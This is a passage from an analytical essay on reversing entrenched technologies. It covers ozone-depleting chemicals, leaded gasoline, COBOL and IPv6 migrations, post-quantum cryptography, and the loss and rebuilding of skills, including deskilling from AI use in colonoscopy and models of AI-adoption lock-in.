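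Part of the remaining problem is that the protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks (ingredients for other products). Countries based this exemption on a 1990s forecast that only 0.5% of this material would escape and that production would decline, and they have yet to correct it. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.6% of production typically escapes. Without new controls, they estimate, this could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about 7 years (range 6 to 11). Feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to the same research as quoted in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). That figure is in tonnes and overstates the growth in danger to ozone, because much of the increase is in HCFC-22, which is far less destructive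 than CFCs.

### Replacements that needed their own controls

HFCs solved the ozone problem, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 global use of HFCs was growing by 10 to 15% a year, largely because they were replacing CFCs and HCFCs. That year, after seven years of negotiation, the parties agreed to bring HFCs under the protocol. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), countries must cut production and use by 80 to 85% from their baselines, with final deadlines between 2036 and 2047. Worldwide production and use peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Secretariat expects the amendment to avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100.

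The switch to HFCs was still a clear improvement, since CFCs are also greenhouse gases. The treaty already had a fund, expert panels and a method for setting deadlines, so countries did not have to create new ones.

American refiners also largely abandoned one of the replacements for lead. In 1979 they began adding MTBE, a liquid made from methanol, to raise the octane of unleaded gasoline. MTBE later leaked from underground tanks into drinking water. Many states banned it, and refiners had almost stopped using it by 2006.

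### Why the harm continues after emissions stop

CFCs stay in the atmosphere until sunlight in the stratosphere breaks them down. If emissions stop completely, the amount left after t years is

N(t) = N₀ exp(−t/T)

where N₀ is the starting amount and T is the gas's atmospheric lifetime. T is the average time a molecule survives, not the half-life, which is about 0.69 times as long. Current estimates of T are about 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12:

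| Years after emissions stop | CFC-11 remaining | CFC-12 remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 91% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 15% | 38% |

The concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere peaked at about 268 parts per trillion around 1994. If emissions had stopped then, it would have fallen to an estimated 166 by 2019, but the measured level was about 226. Leaks from old refrigerators and insulating foam account for much of the difference, along with legal production that continued in poorer countries until 2010 and illegal production after that.

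Ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by only about a third relative to their level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 on average outside the polar regions, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, 79 years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol. The executive summary of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), has been published, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

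Recovery is also hard to see from one year to the next, so the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of the treaty's progress. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026) attributes the size of the 2026 hole to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. It reports that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

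Outside the polar regions, ozone loss is smaller but recovery is slow. Ozone in 2017–2020 was 2% below its 1964–1980 average and had been rising by only about 0.3% a decade, according to *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*. In that paper's high-growth scenario, exhaust from rocket launches reduces ozone by 0.29%, which would cancel about a decade of recovery.

Lead does not break down, so lead from exhaust stays near the surface of roadside soil for centuries unless someone removes or covers it. Wind and traffic stir it back into the air. In London, up to 40% of the lead in airborne particles between 2014 and 2018 came from leaded gasoline, which Britain had banned by 2000.

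Lead leaves the blood within months but can remain in bone for decades, and pregnancy or bone loss in old age may release it again. Doctors can remove some of it, but that does not repair the damage. In a trial of 780 American toddlers with high blood lead, the drug succimer lowered their levels but did not improve their results on later tests of thinking or behaviour. Ending the use of leaded gasoline likewise did not restore abilities that children had already lost. The ozone layer, by contrast, should recover once the chlorine from CFCs is gone, although that will not undo the cancers its thinning has caused.

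These cases are reasonable evidence that entrenched technologies can be withdrawn. Alternatives existed or companies could develop them, and use fell to almost nothing after governments acted. Neither outcome was inevitable, since several countries still mine and use asbestos. But the cases also count against premise 5, that the change will come before lasting harm, and they count more heavily the longer governments waited. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, too late to prevent the ozone hole but in time to prevent much greater damage. In one NASA-led simulation, continued growth in CFC use would have destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065.

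About half a century passed between Henderson's warning about lead and the first large cuts. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre in early childhood. They put the average loss at about six IQ points for people born between 1966 and 1970, forty years after the government's scientists had asked for more research. The estimate relies on assumptions about childhood exposure before national testing began, but even a much smaller loss would have been permanent.

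## COBOL, IPv4 and the cost of replacing what others depend on

Someone who adopts a new internet protocol gains little until others adopt it too, whereas motorists could switch to unleaded gasoline on their own. Old software can be just as hard to replace, because every system that exchanges data with it may also have to change. People usually know that a better option exists, so these cases mainly test premise 4, that those who must act will bear the cost.

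### Increasing returns and the first 400 users

A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. W. Brian Arthur gave the standard model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In it, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Some prefer one and some the other, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people choose it. If the order of arrival happens to put one technology far enough ahead, even people who would otherwise prefer the other choose it, and so does everyone after them.

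Similar arithmetic can keep people from leaving later. Suppose that 1,000 people use an old standard, which is worth 10 to each of them plus 0.01 for every fellow user. A new standard is worth 12 plus 0.01 for every fellow user. At present everyone gets 19.99, and if they all moved everyone would get 21.99. But a person who moves alone gets only 12. If n other people have already moved, moving pays only when

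12 + 0.01n > 10 + 0.01(999 − n)

which is true once 400 others have moved. Each of the first 400 people therefore loses by moving, unless enough others follow.

An authority could order all 1,000 to move on the same day, or a sponsor could compensate the first 400. Designers could also make the new standard work with the old one. The first person to move would then get 21.99 immediately and have no reason to wait.

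These figures leave out the cost of switching. If switching costs each person 1, a person gains by switching only after 450 others have done so. If it costs 3, the group is better off staying where it is, because each person would gain only 2 if everyone switched.

### The dispute over lock-in

Economists disagree about how often people get stuck with an inferior standard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David used the example of the QWERTY keyboard layout, which dates from the 1870s. He cited wartime US Navy experiments with a rival layout that August Dvorak had patented in 1936. Typists who retrained on it reportedly gained enough speed to recover the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

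Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy had compared its groups of typists badly, and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had probably been involved in the tests. In a government trial in 1956, QWERTY typists who received extra training improved more than those who had retrained on Dvorak's layout. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that lock-in is a mistake only if switching would be worth its full cost, and that such cases are rare. They also argued that the owner of a better standard can profit by paying early users to adopt it. David replied that their definition rules out nearly every example in advance.

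Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about keyboards, but their general remedy needs an owner, and nobody owns the internet's addressing system. The claim that choices can be revisited can also fail when nobody is making an economic mistake. If people chose badly at the start and switching has since become too expensive to be worthwhile, they are right to stay, but they still can't cheaply undo the original choice.

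### Why governments still use COBOL

COBOL is a programming language that a committee of American computer makers and users began designing in 1959 for business records. It handles decimal arithmetic exactly and processes large batches of records well, so many old COBOL programs still work reliably.

COBOL programs are difficult for agencies to replace. A program that calculates unemployment benefits may contain fifty years of amendments, court settlements and exceptions, some of which may be recorded nowhere else. Programmers who work only from the current statute will miss some of these rules. The program also exchanges files with tax offices, banks and other agencies, which expect a fixed format. Many of the people who understood it have retired. Keeping the old system costs a little more in maintenance each year, but an official who replaces it risks a public failure, and most of the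 benefit may go to a successor.

The pandemic showed the harm in delaying the replacement of old computer systems. New unemployment claims in the United States rose from under 300,000 a week in mid-March 2020 to about six million two weeks later. New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL. Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits, partly because many states' computers could not quickly calculate a supplement based on each worker's wages. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that, as a result, about two-thirds of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned.

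*COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, by the economist Michael Navarrete, compares states that processed unemployment claims in COBOL with states that had newer systems. It finds longer delays in the COBOL states and estimates that card spending fell 2.8 percentage points more there than in the other states. But newer systems also had problems. Florida had replaced its system in 2013, and the new one failed so often in 2020 that the state handed out paper forms. In New Jersey, according to the historian Mar Hicks, the COBOL mainframe kept working, and the trouble was in the newer website where people filed their claims.

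In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, named ten critical federal systems that needed replacing. They were between 8 and 51 years old and together cost about $337 million a year to run. By early 2025 agencies had finished modernising only three. That July the GAO published a new list of 11 systems. Eight used outdated programming languages and seven had known security weaknesses. Agencies were spending about 80% of a technology budget of more than $100 billion on running and maintaining existing technology.

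Replacing an old system can fail, as it did in Pennsylvania. In 2006 the state hired IBM to replace its unemployment system for about $110 million. It ended the contract in 2013, when the project was nearly four years late and had no clear route to completion. The state later sued, saying it had paid about $170 million. It moved off its old mainframe in 2021 with a different contractor.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia succeeded in replacing its core banking software. It began in 2008 and moved its products to the new system in stages over about five years. The bank had expected to spend A$580 million but spent more than A$1 billion. It could pay for the overrun, had the authority to make every department move, and kept the savings. A state agency typically has to ask legislators for more money each year, and much of the benefit of its work goes to claimants.

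### What AI code translation has changed

AI has sharply reduced the work of reading and rewriting old code. Morgan Stanley told The Wall Street Journal in June 2025 that a tool it had built on OpenAI's models had processed nine million lines of old code since January, saving developers about 280,000 hours. The tool describes in plain English what the code does, and programmers use the description to write a modern version. In February 2026 Anthropic advertised Claude Code as a tool for mapping and documenting COBOL systems, and shares in IBM, the main maker of mainframes, fell by about 13% in a day. The fall reflected investors' expectations and does not measure how many agencies had completed a migration.

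The savings from cheaper code translation depend on what else a project involves. Suppose a replacement costs $100 million, with $40 million spent on understanding and rewriting the code. The other $60 million pays for testing, moving records, changing the linked systems, and running the old and new versions side by side. If AI cuts the first part by 90%, the project still costs $64 million. AI can also reduce the cost of testing by generating thousands of cases and comparing the two systems' results. But when the old program treats a claimant in a way that no statute explains, an official with legal authority has to decide whether that is an error or a rule worth keeping.

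AI translation therefore strengthens the claim that old software can be revisited, because it lowers the cost of replacing it. But if an agency accepts a million lines of AI-written code that none of its staff have studied, it will again depend on rules that nobody there understands.

### IPv4 and its incompatible successor

Every packet of data on the internet carries the addresses of the computers sending and receiving it. Engineers specified Internet Protocol version 4 (IPv4) in 1981 with 32-bit addresses, which allow about 4.3 billion combinations, fewer than one for each person alive today. They foresaw the shortage and published a successor, IPv6, in December 1995. Its 128-bit addresses provide enough combinations for any foreseeable use.

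IPv6 could not be fully compatible with IPv4, because an IPv4 packet has no room for a longer address. A computer that supports only IPv4 cannot exchange packets directly with an IPv6 address. The designers expected everyone to run both systems for a while and then turn off IPv4. But as long as some websites used only IPv4, every network still needed IPv4 addresses to reach them. A company that added IPv6 early paid for equipment and training but could reach almost nobody new.

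Address sharing then gave companies a cheaper way to cope with the shortage of addresses. A home router gives each device a private address that works only inside the house. When a phone requests a web page, the router replaces the phone's private address with its own public one, adds a number to identify the connection, and records the pairing in a table. When the reply arrives, the router looks up the number and passes the page to the phone. Internet providers do the same on a larger scale, so hundreds of customers can share one address.

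Address sharing makes it hard for outside computers to start a connection to a device behind the router, which hampers video calls and games. If a website blocks one abusive customer's address, it may also block everyone else who shares that address. But a company could adopt sharing alone and benefit at once, whereas IPv6 was useful only if others adopted it too. Each company that adopted sharing also reduced the pressure on all of them to move to IPv6.

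The central reserve of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011. Companies then began buying addresses from one another, and in 2024 Amazon's cloud business started charging customers about $44 a year for each public IPv4 address. Scarcity gave individual firms a reason to switch to IPv6. Growing mobile networks were among the most enthusiastic adopters because they needed many more addresses than they could easily obtain. Their translation equipment lets IPv6 phones reach IPv4 websites, which partly provides the compatibility that IPv6's original design lacked.

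By 2026 roughly half of Google's users were connecting over IPv6, with much higher shares in France and India. This substantial change took thirty years, and most of those users still rely on IPv4 to reach other sites. In terms of the four senses of reversal, the alternative has been built, but people have not stopped using IPv4.

### The forced switch of 1983 and the Year 2000 repairs

The internet's founders replaced a basic protocol in about a year. Their network, the ARPANET, linked a few hundred computers at universities, military sites and contractors. The US Defense Department paid for it and decided who could connect. In November 1981 the engineer Jon Postel published a plan to replace the network's original protocol with TCP/IP, the protocol family that includes IPv4. Sites had all of 1982 to prepare, while some machines relayed messages between the two systems.

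Many sites delayed, so the network's managers temporarily blocked the old protocol twice in 1982 to show that they were serious. On January 1, 1983, they stopped carrying it altogether. Some sites were not ready and needed months to reconnect properly. But nobody had to be one of the first 400 in the worked example, because everyone had to move at the same time. No organisation has that kind of authority over today's internet, which has billions of users in nearly every country.

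The Year 2000 problem had a fixed deadline. To save memory, early programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900 and calculate that someone born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs, and few serious failures followed.

Some critics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, because countries such as Italy and South Korea prepared less and also had few problems. But those countries may have relied less on old computers, and they benefited from software that foreign suppliers had already fixed. The comparison suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, but not that most organisations could safely have done nothing.

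Premise 4 held because each organisation could see that its own payroll or billing would fail, and could usually prevent that by repairing its own code, without persuading the rest of the world to adopt a new standard. Most organisations also repaired their code rather than replacing it. With a common method called windowing, a program would read 00 to 19, for example, as 2000 to 2019, and higher numbers as years in the 1900s. This left the old COBOL in place and only postponed the problem, and a few of these programs failed in January 2020.

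### Post-quantum cryptography as a live test

Engineers are now attempting another large replacement on the internet, this time of the most common methods of public-key cryptography. These methods let two computers agree on a secret key without earlier contact and let a website prove its identity with a digital signature, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break them. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different mathematics, and NIST, the US standards agency, published its first standards for it in 2024.

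American agencies originally had until 2035 to complete the move to quantum-resistant encryption. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed an order setting earlier deadlines for their most important systems (The Hacker News, 2026). The budget office's instructions, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), keep 2035 as the target for the remaining systems. National security systems follow separate rules, and new purchases for them must use quantum-resistant methods from January 1, 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

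On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their migrations, because AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in cryptography already in use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies brought forward their migrations, and so did Cloudflare (2026), which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites.

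| Who must move | Earlier target | New target |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies' priority systems, for agreeing on keys | 2035 | End of 2030 |
| US agencies' priority systems, for digital signatures | 2035 | End of 2031 |
| Cloudflare, all systems | 2029 | 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, own systems | "Several years out" | First half of 2027 |

The companies had learned that waiting was more dangerous than they thought, but the technical work did not become easier in the first week of December. This suggests that their earlier dates depended more on what they were willing to spend than on how fast they could move. But new targets are still only promises, and the US government's next major target is four years away.

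One half of the change is already well advanced. According to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026), 73% of human connections to Cloudflare use post-quantum methods to agree on a key. The designers avoided IPv6's main difficulty by letting old and new methods work side by side. A browser offers the server an old method and a new one. If the server supports the new one, the two computers combine the results of both methods, so an eavesdropper has to break both. Otherwise, they use the old method alone. A browser maker can therefore add the new method without losing connections, and can update millions of users without asking each of them to decide.

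Digital signatures are harder to replace. A website that obtains a post-quantum certificate (the file that proves its identity) is still exposed while browsers accept the old kind, because an attacker who can forge an old certificate can impersonate the site. A site is fully protected only when browsers reject old certificates, and any site that has not upgraded by then will stop working in those browsers. This is closer to the ARPANET's forced switch, except that several browser makers and thousands of organisations have to agree on the timing. Post-quantum signatures are also larger, which slows some connections. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue the new certificates by the end of March 2027.

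The slowest systems to migrate will probably be those that were already hard to replace. Vought notes that agencies have identified old systems that would be too difficult or too expensive to migrate, and tells them to prioritise replacing or retiring any that cannot support the new methods. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that some equipment on sale now may have the same problem later. Many organisations don't know everywhere they use cryptography, so the NSA's list of steps begins with an inventory, as the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points out. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a company that sells migration tools, told Otto that operators of critical infrastructure would struggle most, because they may lack the money and staff to move quickly.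 A small water utility, for example, may not be able to afford a migration that a large technology company could pay for itself.

The budget office also wants to make the next replacement cheaper, so it tells agencies to select their cryptographic method in a settings file instead of writing it into each program. An administrator can then change the method without a new version of the software. This may be useful fairly soon. In separate research published a few days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic weakened some of the mathematics behind two of the new standards. It found no practical way to break them, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run.

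Even a fast migration cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA's advisory, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they can. If a diplomat's cable from 2024 must stay secret until 2050 and a foreign agency has stored a copy, replacing the embassy's software in 2027 will not protect that copy.

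## Rebuilding skills and technical knowledge after they lapse

Retirements have made old COBOL programs hard to replace, and they can also make it hard to restore an earlier way of working. An organisation may have the money and authority to go back to it but nobody left who knows how. This is a problem for premise 3, that the alternative will still exist or people will be able to rebuild it.

### Tacit knowledge and the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons

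Tacit knowledge is skill that practitioners have but documents do not fully record. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. Published papers described the design, but every team that got a laser working had been in contact with people who already had one.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" in a limited sense if design and testing stopped for a generation. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who said that their computer programs left out a good deal of the physics. Designers had to judge which approximations to trust, and they learned this over years of working beside older colleagues and comparing predictions with test results. Once that judgment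 was lost, anyone who wanted nuclear weapons would have to work much of it out again, even though the drawings would survive.

They also compared later bomb projects with the original American one, which took about three years. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but did not test its copy until 1949. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war, but it decided to build its own bomb in 1947 and then took nearly six years. These comparisons are weaker than they look, because much of the time went on producing plutonium, which requires reactors and chemical plants however good the documents are.

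The best evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is an experiment in the 1960s, in which the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. Within three years they had a design that experts thought would work, though they never had to build it. The argument is therefore more convincing for manufacturing, and for compact modern warheads, than for the design of a crude bomb.

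### Four attempts to start again

The United States and Britain have since had to restart several kinds of nuclear work:

| What lapsed | When | What happened on restarting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank, a US warhead material | 1989 | Usable material in 2008, about eight years after the decision to refurbish the warhead | $69 million over budget |
| British nuclear submarine design | 1990s | First Astute-class submarine nearly five years late | £1.35 billion over budget for the first three |
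| US production of plutonium pits | 1989 | About 30 made between 2007 and 2011; first of a new type approved in 2024 | $18–24 billion, estimated in 2023, to reach full production |
| US production of plutonium-238 | 1988 | First 50 grams in 2015, after about two years of funded work | Roughly $15 million a year at first |

The composition of Fogbank is secret. The GAO reported in 2009 that the Tennessee plant that made it had kept few records, and that almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Engineers built a new facility and followed the surviving records, but the product was not good enough. According to a Los Alamos journal, the modern cleaning process removed an essential impurity that the original workers had not known was in their raw material.

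Interviewing every retired worker would therefore not have solved the problem, because none of them had the missing information. Using a substitute material was also risky, because the United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992 and designers could not explode a warhead containing the substitute to check that it worked.

Britain was short of experienced people when it ordered the Astute class of nuclear submarines in 1997. It had designed its previous class in the 1980s. By 1997 the shipyard at Barrow had shrunk from about 13,000 workers to about 3,000, and the defence ministry had cut its own engineering staff. The remaining designers also had to learn new three-dimensional design software. From 2003 the American submarine builder Electric Boat sent staff, so Britain partly recovered the capability with help from an ally that had kept its own. Lost skill does not explain the whole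 overrun, because the original price was also unrealistic.

A pit is the plutonium core of a warhead. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made more than a thousand a year at its peak, but production ended in 1989, the year federal agents raided the plant over suspected environmental crimes. Scientists at Los Alamos had kept working with plutonium, so they understood the metal, but they did not make a pit fit for the stockpile until 2007. Safety problems then halted much of the laboratory's plutonium work in 2013. Congress wants at least 80 pits a year by 2030, and officials have said they will miss that date. Los Alamos has shown that it can make a few pits, and the main obstacles to making 80 a year are buildings, trained operators and modern safety standards.

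Restarting plutonium-238 production went much better. The isotope's heat powers spacecraft, and after American production ended, the United States bought it from Russia. When NASA paid to restart production, Oak Ridge National Laboratory already had a suitable reactor and a plant for handling highly radioactive material, because it had kept both running to make other isotopes. Some of the new plutonium went to Mars on the Perseverance rover in 2020. Increasing output was slower, and a half-kilogram shipment in 2023 was the largest since the restart.

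These cases support premise 3 if there is plenty of time to rebuild. People restored each capability, at least on a small scale, but three of the four restarts took much longer than planned or are still incomplete. The success at Oak Ridge suggests that people can keep a skill by doing related work. The imaginary hospital's radiologists, for example, would have resumed reading chest scans more easily if they had spent the four years reading other kinds of scans.

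### Whether anyone could rebuild the Saturn V

NASA has the plans for the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, although people often say that nobody could now build it because NASA lost the blueprints. The plans are on microfilm, and a federal archive in Georgia holds a large collection of other Saturn documents.

A more serious version of the claim is that the plans are not enough. In 2012 and 2013 a team of young NASA engineers took apart a surviving F-1, the engine in the rocket's first stage. As *Ars Technica* reported in 2013, they found that the original builders had adjusted each engine by hand and had not recorded every change. The team scanned the parts to make a computer model, refurbished the gas generator that drove the engine's fuel pumps, and fired the generator successfully. Two companies then proposed an updated F-1 with far fewer parts, but NASA did not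 adopt it.

An exact copy of the Saturn V would be slow and expensive to make, since many of the suppliers are gone and much of the electronics is obsolete. NASA wanted a heavy rocket rather than a replica, so it designed the Space Launch System, which first flew in 2022, almost half a century after the last Saturn V launch. The capability did lapse in that time, as the popular claim says, but the claim is wrong about the blueprints and mostly wrong about what is possible.

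### Pilots' manual and cognitive skills

In these industrial cases the work stopped, but automation can erode a skill while the work continues, because people supervise a machine instead of doing the task themselves.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two ever practised with all the main automatic aids turned off. When they flew by hand on the approach to the destination area, they strayed from the assigned altitude in 10% of cases, compared with 2% on autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers judged that these hand-eye skills were mostly intact.

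The pilots had more trouble with cognitive tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. All 16 had learned to navigate with radio beacons, but none had practised recently. When they navigated this way, they missed an assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight while using automation tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks.

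This result fits a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. After four months without flying, newly trained pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills but forgotten much of what they had learned about procedures. The 2014 study can't show how much its pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them before they began to rely on automation.

*Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study, found that hand-flying also suffers. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots, who landed by hand using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. This does not necessarily contradict the smaller study, which counted only large errors and had too few pilots to detect a modest decline. Long-haul pilots also make fewer flights each month, so automation is only part of the reason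 they lack practice.

### Endoscopists after using AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

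The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the free time with other patients. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

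Another result from the same study also suggests that AI was not the whole cause. After AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used it, a lower rate than before they had it. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. But if AI helps doctors find adenomas, as most trials suggest, a change in the patients or the workload would explain the low rate more easily than a loss of unaided skill. However, Budzyń and colleagues note that the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so not every change in the patients would have lowered the rate.

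A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
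|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. But this is not a strict replication, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone, which would make reversal easier.

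The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. AI also did not improve their results, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

A three-year study at one Japanese centre, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), also found that detection without AI did not decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Reliance on AI could plausibly make doctors less attentive when they work without it, but there is no good evidence yet of a lasting loss of skill.

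### How a population could become stuck

If skills erode, a whole profession might come to depend on AI even though each person remains free to stop using it. Lambiotte (2026) explores this possibility with a mathematical model in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*.

Each person in the model works either with AI or without it. Work without AI is worth the person's own skill, s, which ranges from 0 to 1. Work with AI is worth the same amount, b, for everyone. Skill changes over time at these rates:

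without AI: ds/dt = λ(1 − s)

with AI: ds/dt = −λs

The constant λ sets how fast people learn and forget. From time to time, each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague and may copy how they work, which is more likely if the colleague's work is worth more. In the paper's main example, if people do this once a week, λ is 0.2 per week. Someone who starts with no skill and works without AI then reaches a skill of 0.18 after one week and 0.63 after five.

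Suppose first that everyone is an expert, with a skill of 1. If one person tries AI, others will copy them only if AI work is worth more than expert work, so AI spreads only when b is above 1.

Now suppose everyone has used AI for years and has no skill left. One person, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, stops using it. At first the holdout's work is worth almost nothing. If b is 0.6, the holdout will typically give up within a week or two, before relearning much. The population returns to unaided work only if each holdout persuades, on average, more than one AI user to switch before giving up. This happens when the holdout's average skill during the time without AI is greater than b. In the example, b has to fall below about 0.32.

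When an AI system's work is worth between 0.32 and 1, either way of working can persist. Experts have no reason to adopt AI, and AI users do not go back to working without it, even though everyone would eventually do better work that way. This hysteresis could defeat an attempt to revisit a decision to adopt AI. For example, an audit might show that a system makes hidden mistakes, so its work is worth 0.6 rather than the 1.2 people had believed. People who have lost their skill would keep using it, even though experts would never have adopted a system worth 0.6.

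The speed of relearning sets the point of return. After long reliance everyone's skill is close to zero, however quickly or slowly it disappeared, so a holdout's prospects depend only on how fast skill comes back. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the return threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. When copying depends only slightly on whose work is better, the threshold is approximately

ρ / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is twice the speed of relearning divided by how often people reconsider. In the example ρ is 0.4, which gives 0.29, close to the exact figure. The formula also shows that the threshold rises when people reconsider less often, because holdouts then have longer to practise. A one-week trial of working without AI would therefore make the old way look worse than it is.

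Faster forgetting also lowers the share of AI users at which the population tips into full reliance. When b is 0.6 and people's skills have had time to adjust, that share is about 59%. If skills fade twice as fast, it is 48%.

A temporary advantage can also have a lasting effect. Lambiotte simulated a population that mostly worked without AI at a b of 0.6, then temporarily raised b to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. People in this version sometimes choose at random, which narrows the range of b where both states persist to 0.48–0.82. After b returned to 0.6, every simulated population went back to unaided work if the increase had lasted 15 weeks, but none did if it had lasted 17.

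These results come from a model that Lambiotte did not fit to data, and nobody has observed them in a real workforce. The model assumes that everyone is alike, that anyone may copy anyone else, and that people look only at how well colleagues are doing now, without thinking ahead. It also assumes that AI work is equally good whether or not the user is skilled. When Lambiotte let skilled users get better results from AI, the range in which a population could get stuck became much narrower. This range also shrinks, and can disappear, if AI work loses value as more people produce similar things.

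For the revisiting claim, the most important thing the model leaves out is authority. In the model, holdouts have to persuade their colleagues one at a time, but a hospital can order everyone to stop using a system and pay for their retraining, much as the ARPANET's managers ended the old protocol on a single day. The model is more relevant to freelancers, students and programmers who choose their own tools. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) presents a closely related model that also produces two stable states, and suggests that open-ended tasks are less likely than closed ones to get stuck at high adoption.

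### A critical level of AI capability

In simulations by Park, Kim and Han (2026, *The enrichment paradox*), people keep most of their skill while AI is well below expert level, then lose it abruptly as AI approaches that level. On a scale where an expert's ability is 1, average human skill stays above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80. Skill falls to 0.59 when AI reaches 0.85, and to 0.16 at 0.90.

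This threshold of about 0.85 is where dependence begins, whereas Lambiotte's 0.32 is the point of return from it. Lambiotte's threshold for entering dependence is 1, or 0.82 when people sometimes choose at random. Its similarity to 0.85 is probably a coincidence, because both 0.82 and 0.85 change with the assumptions.

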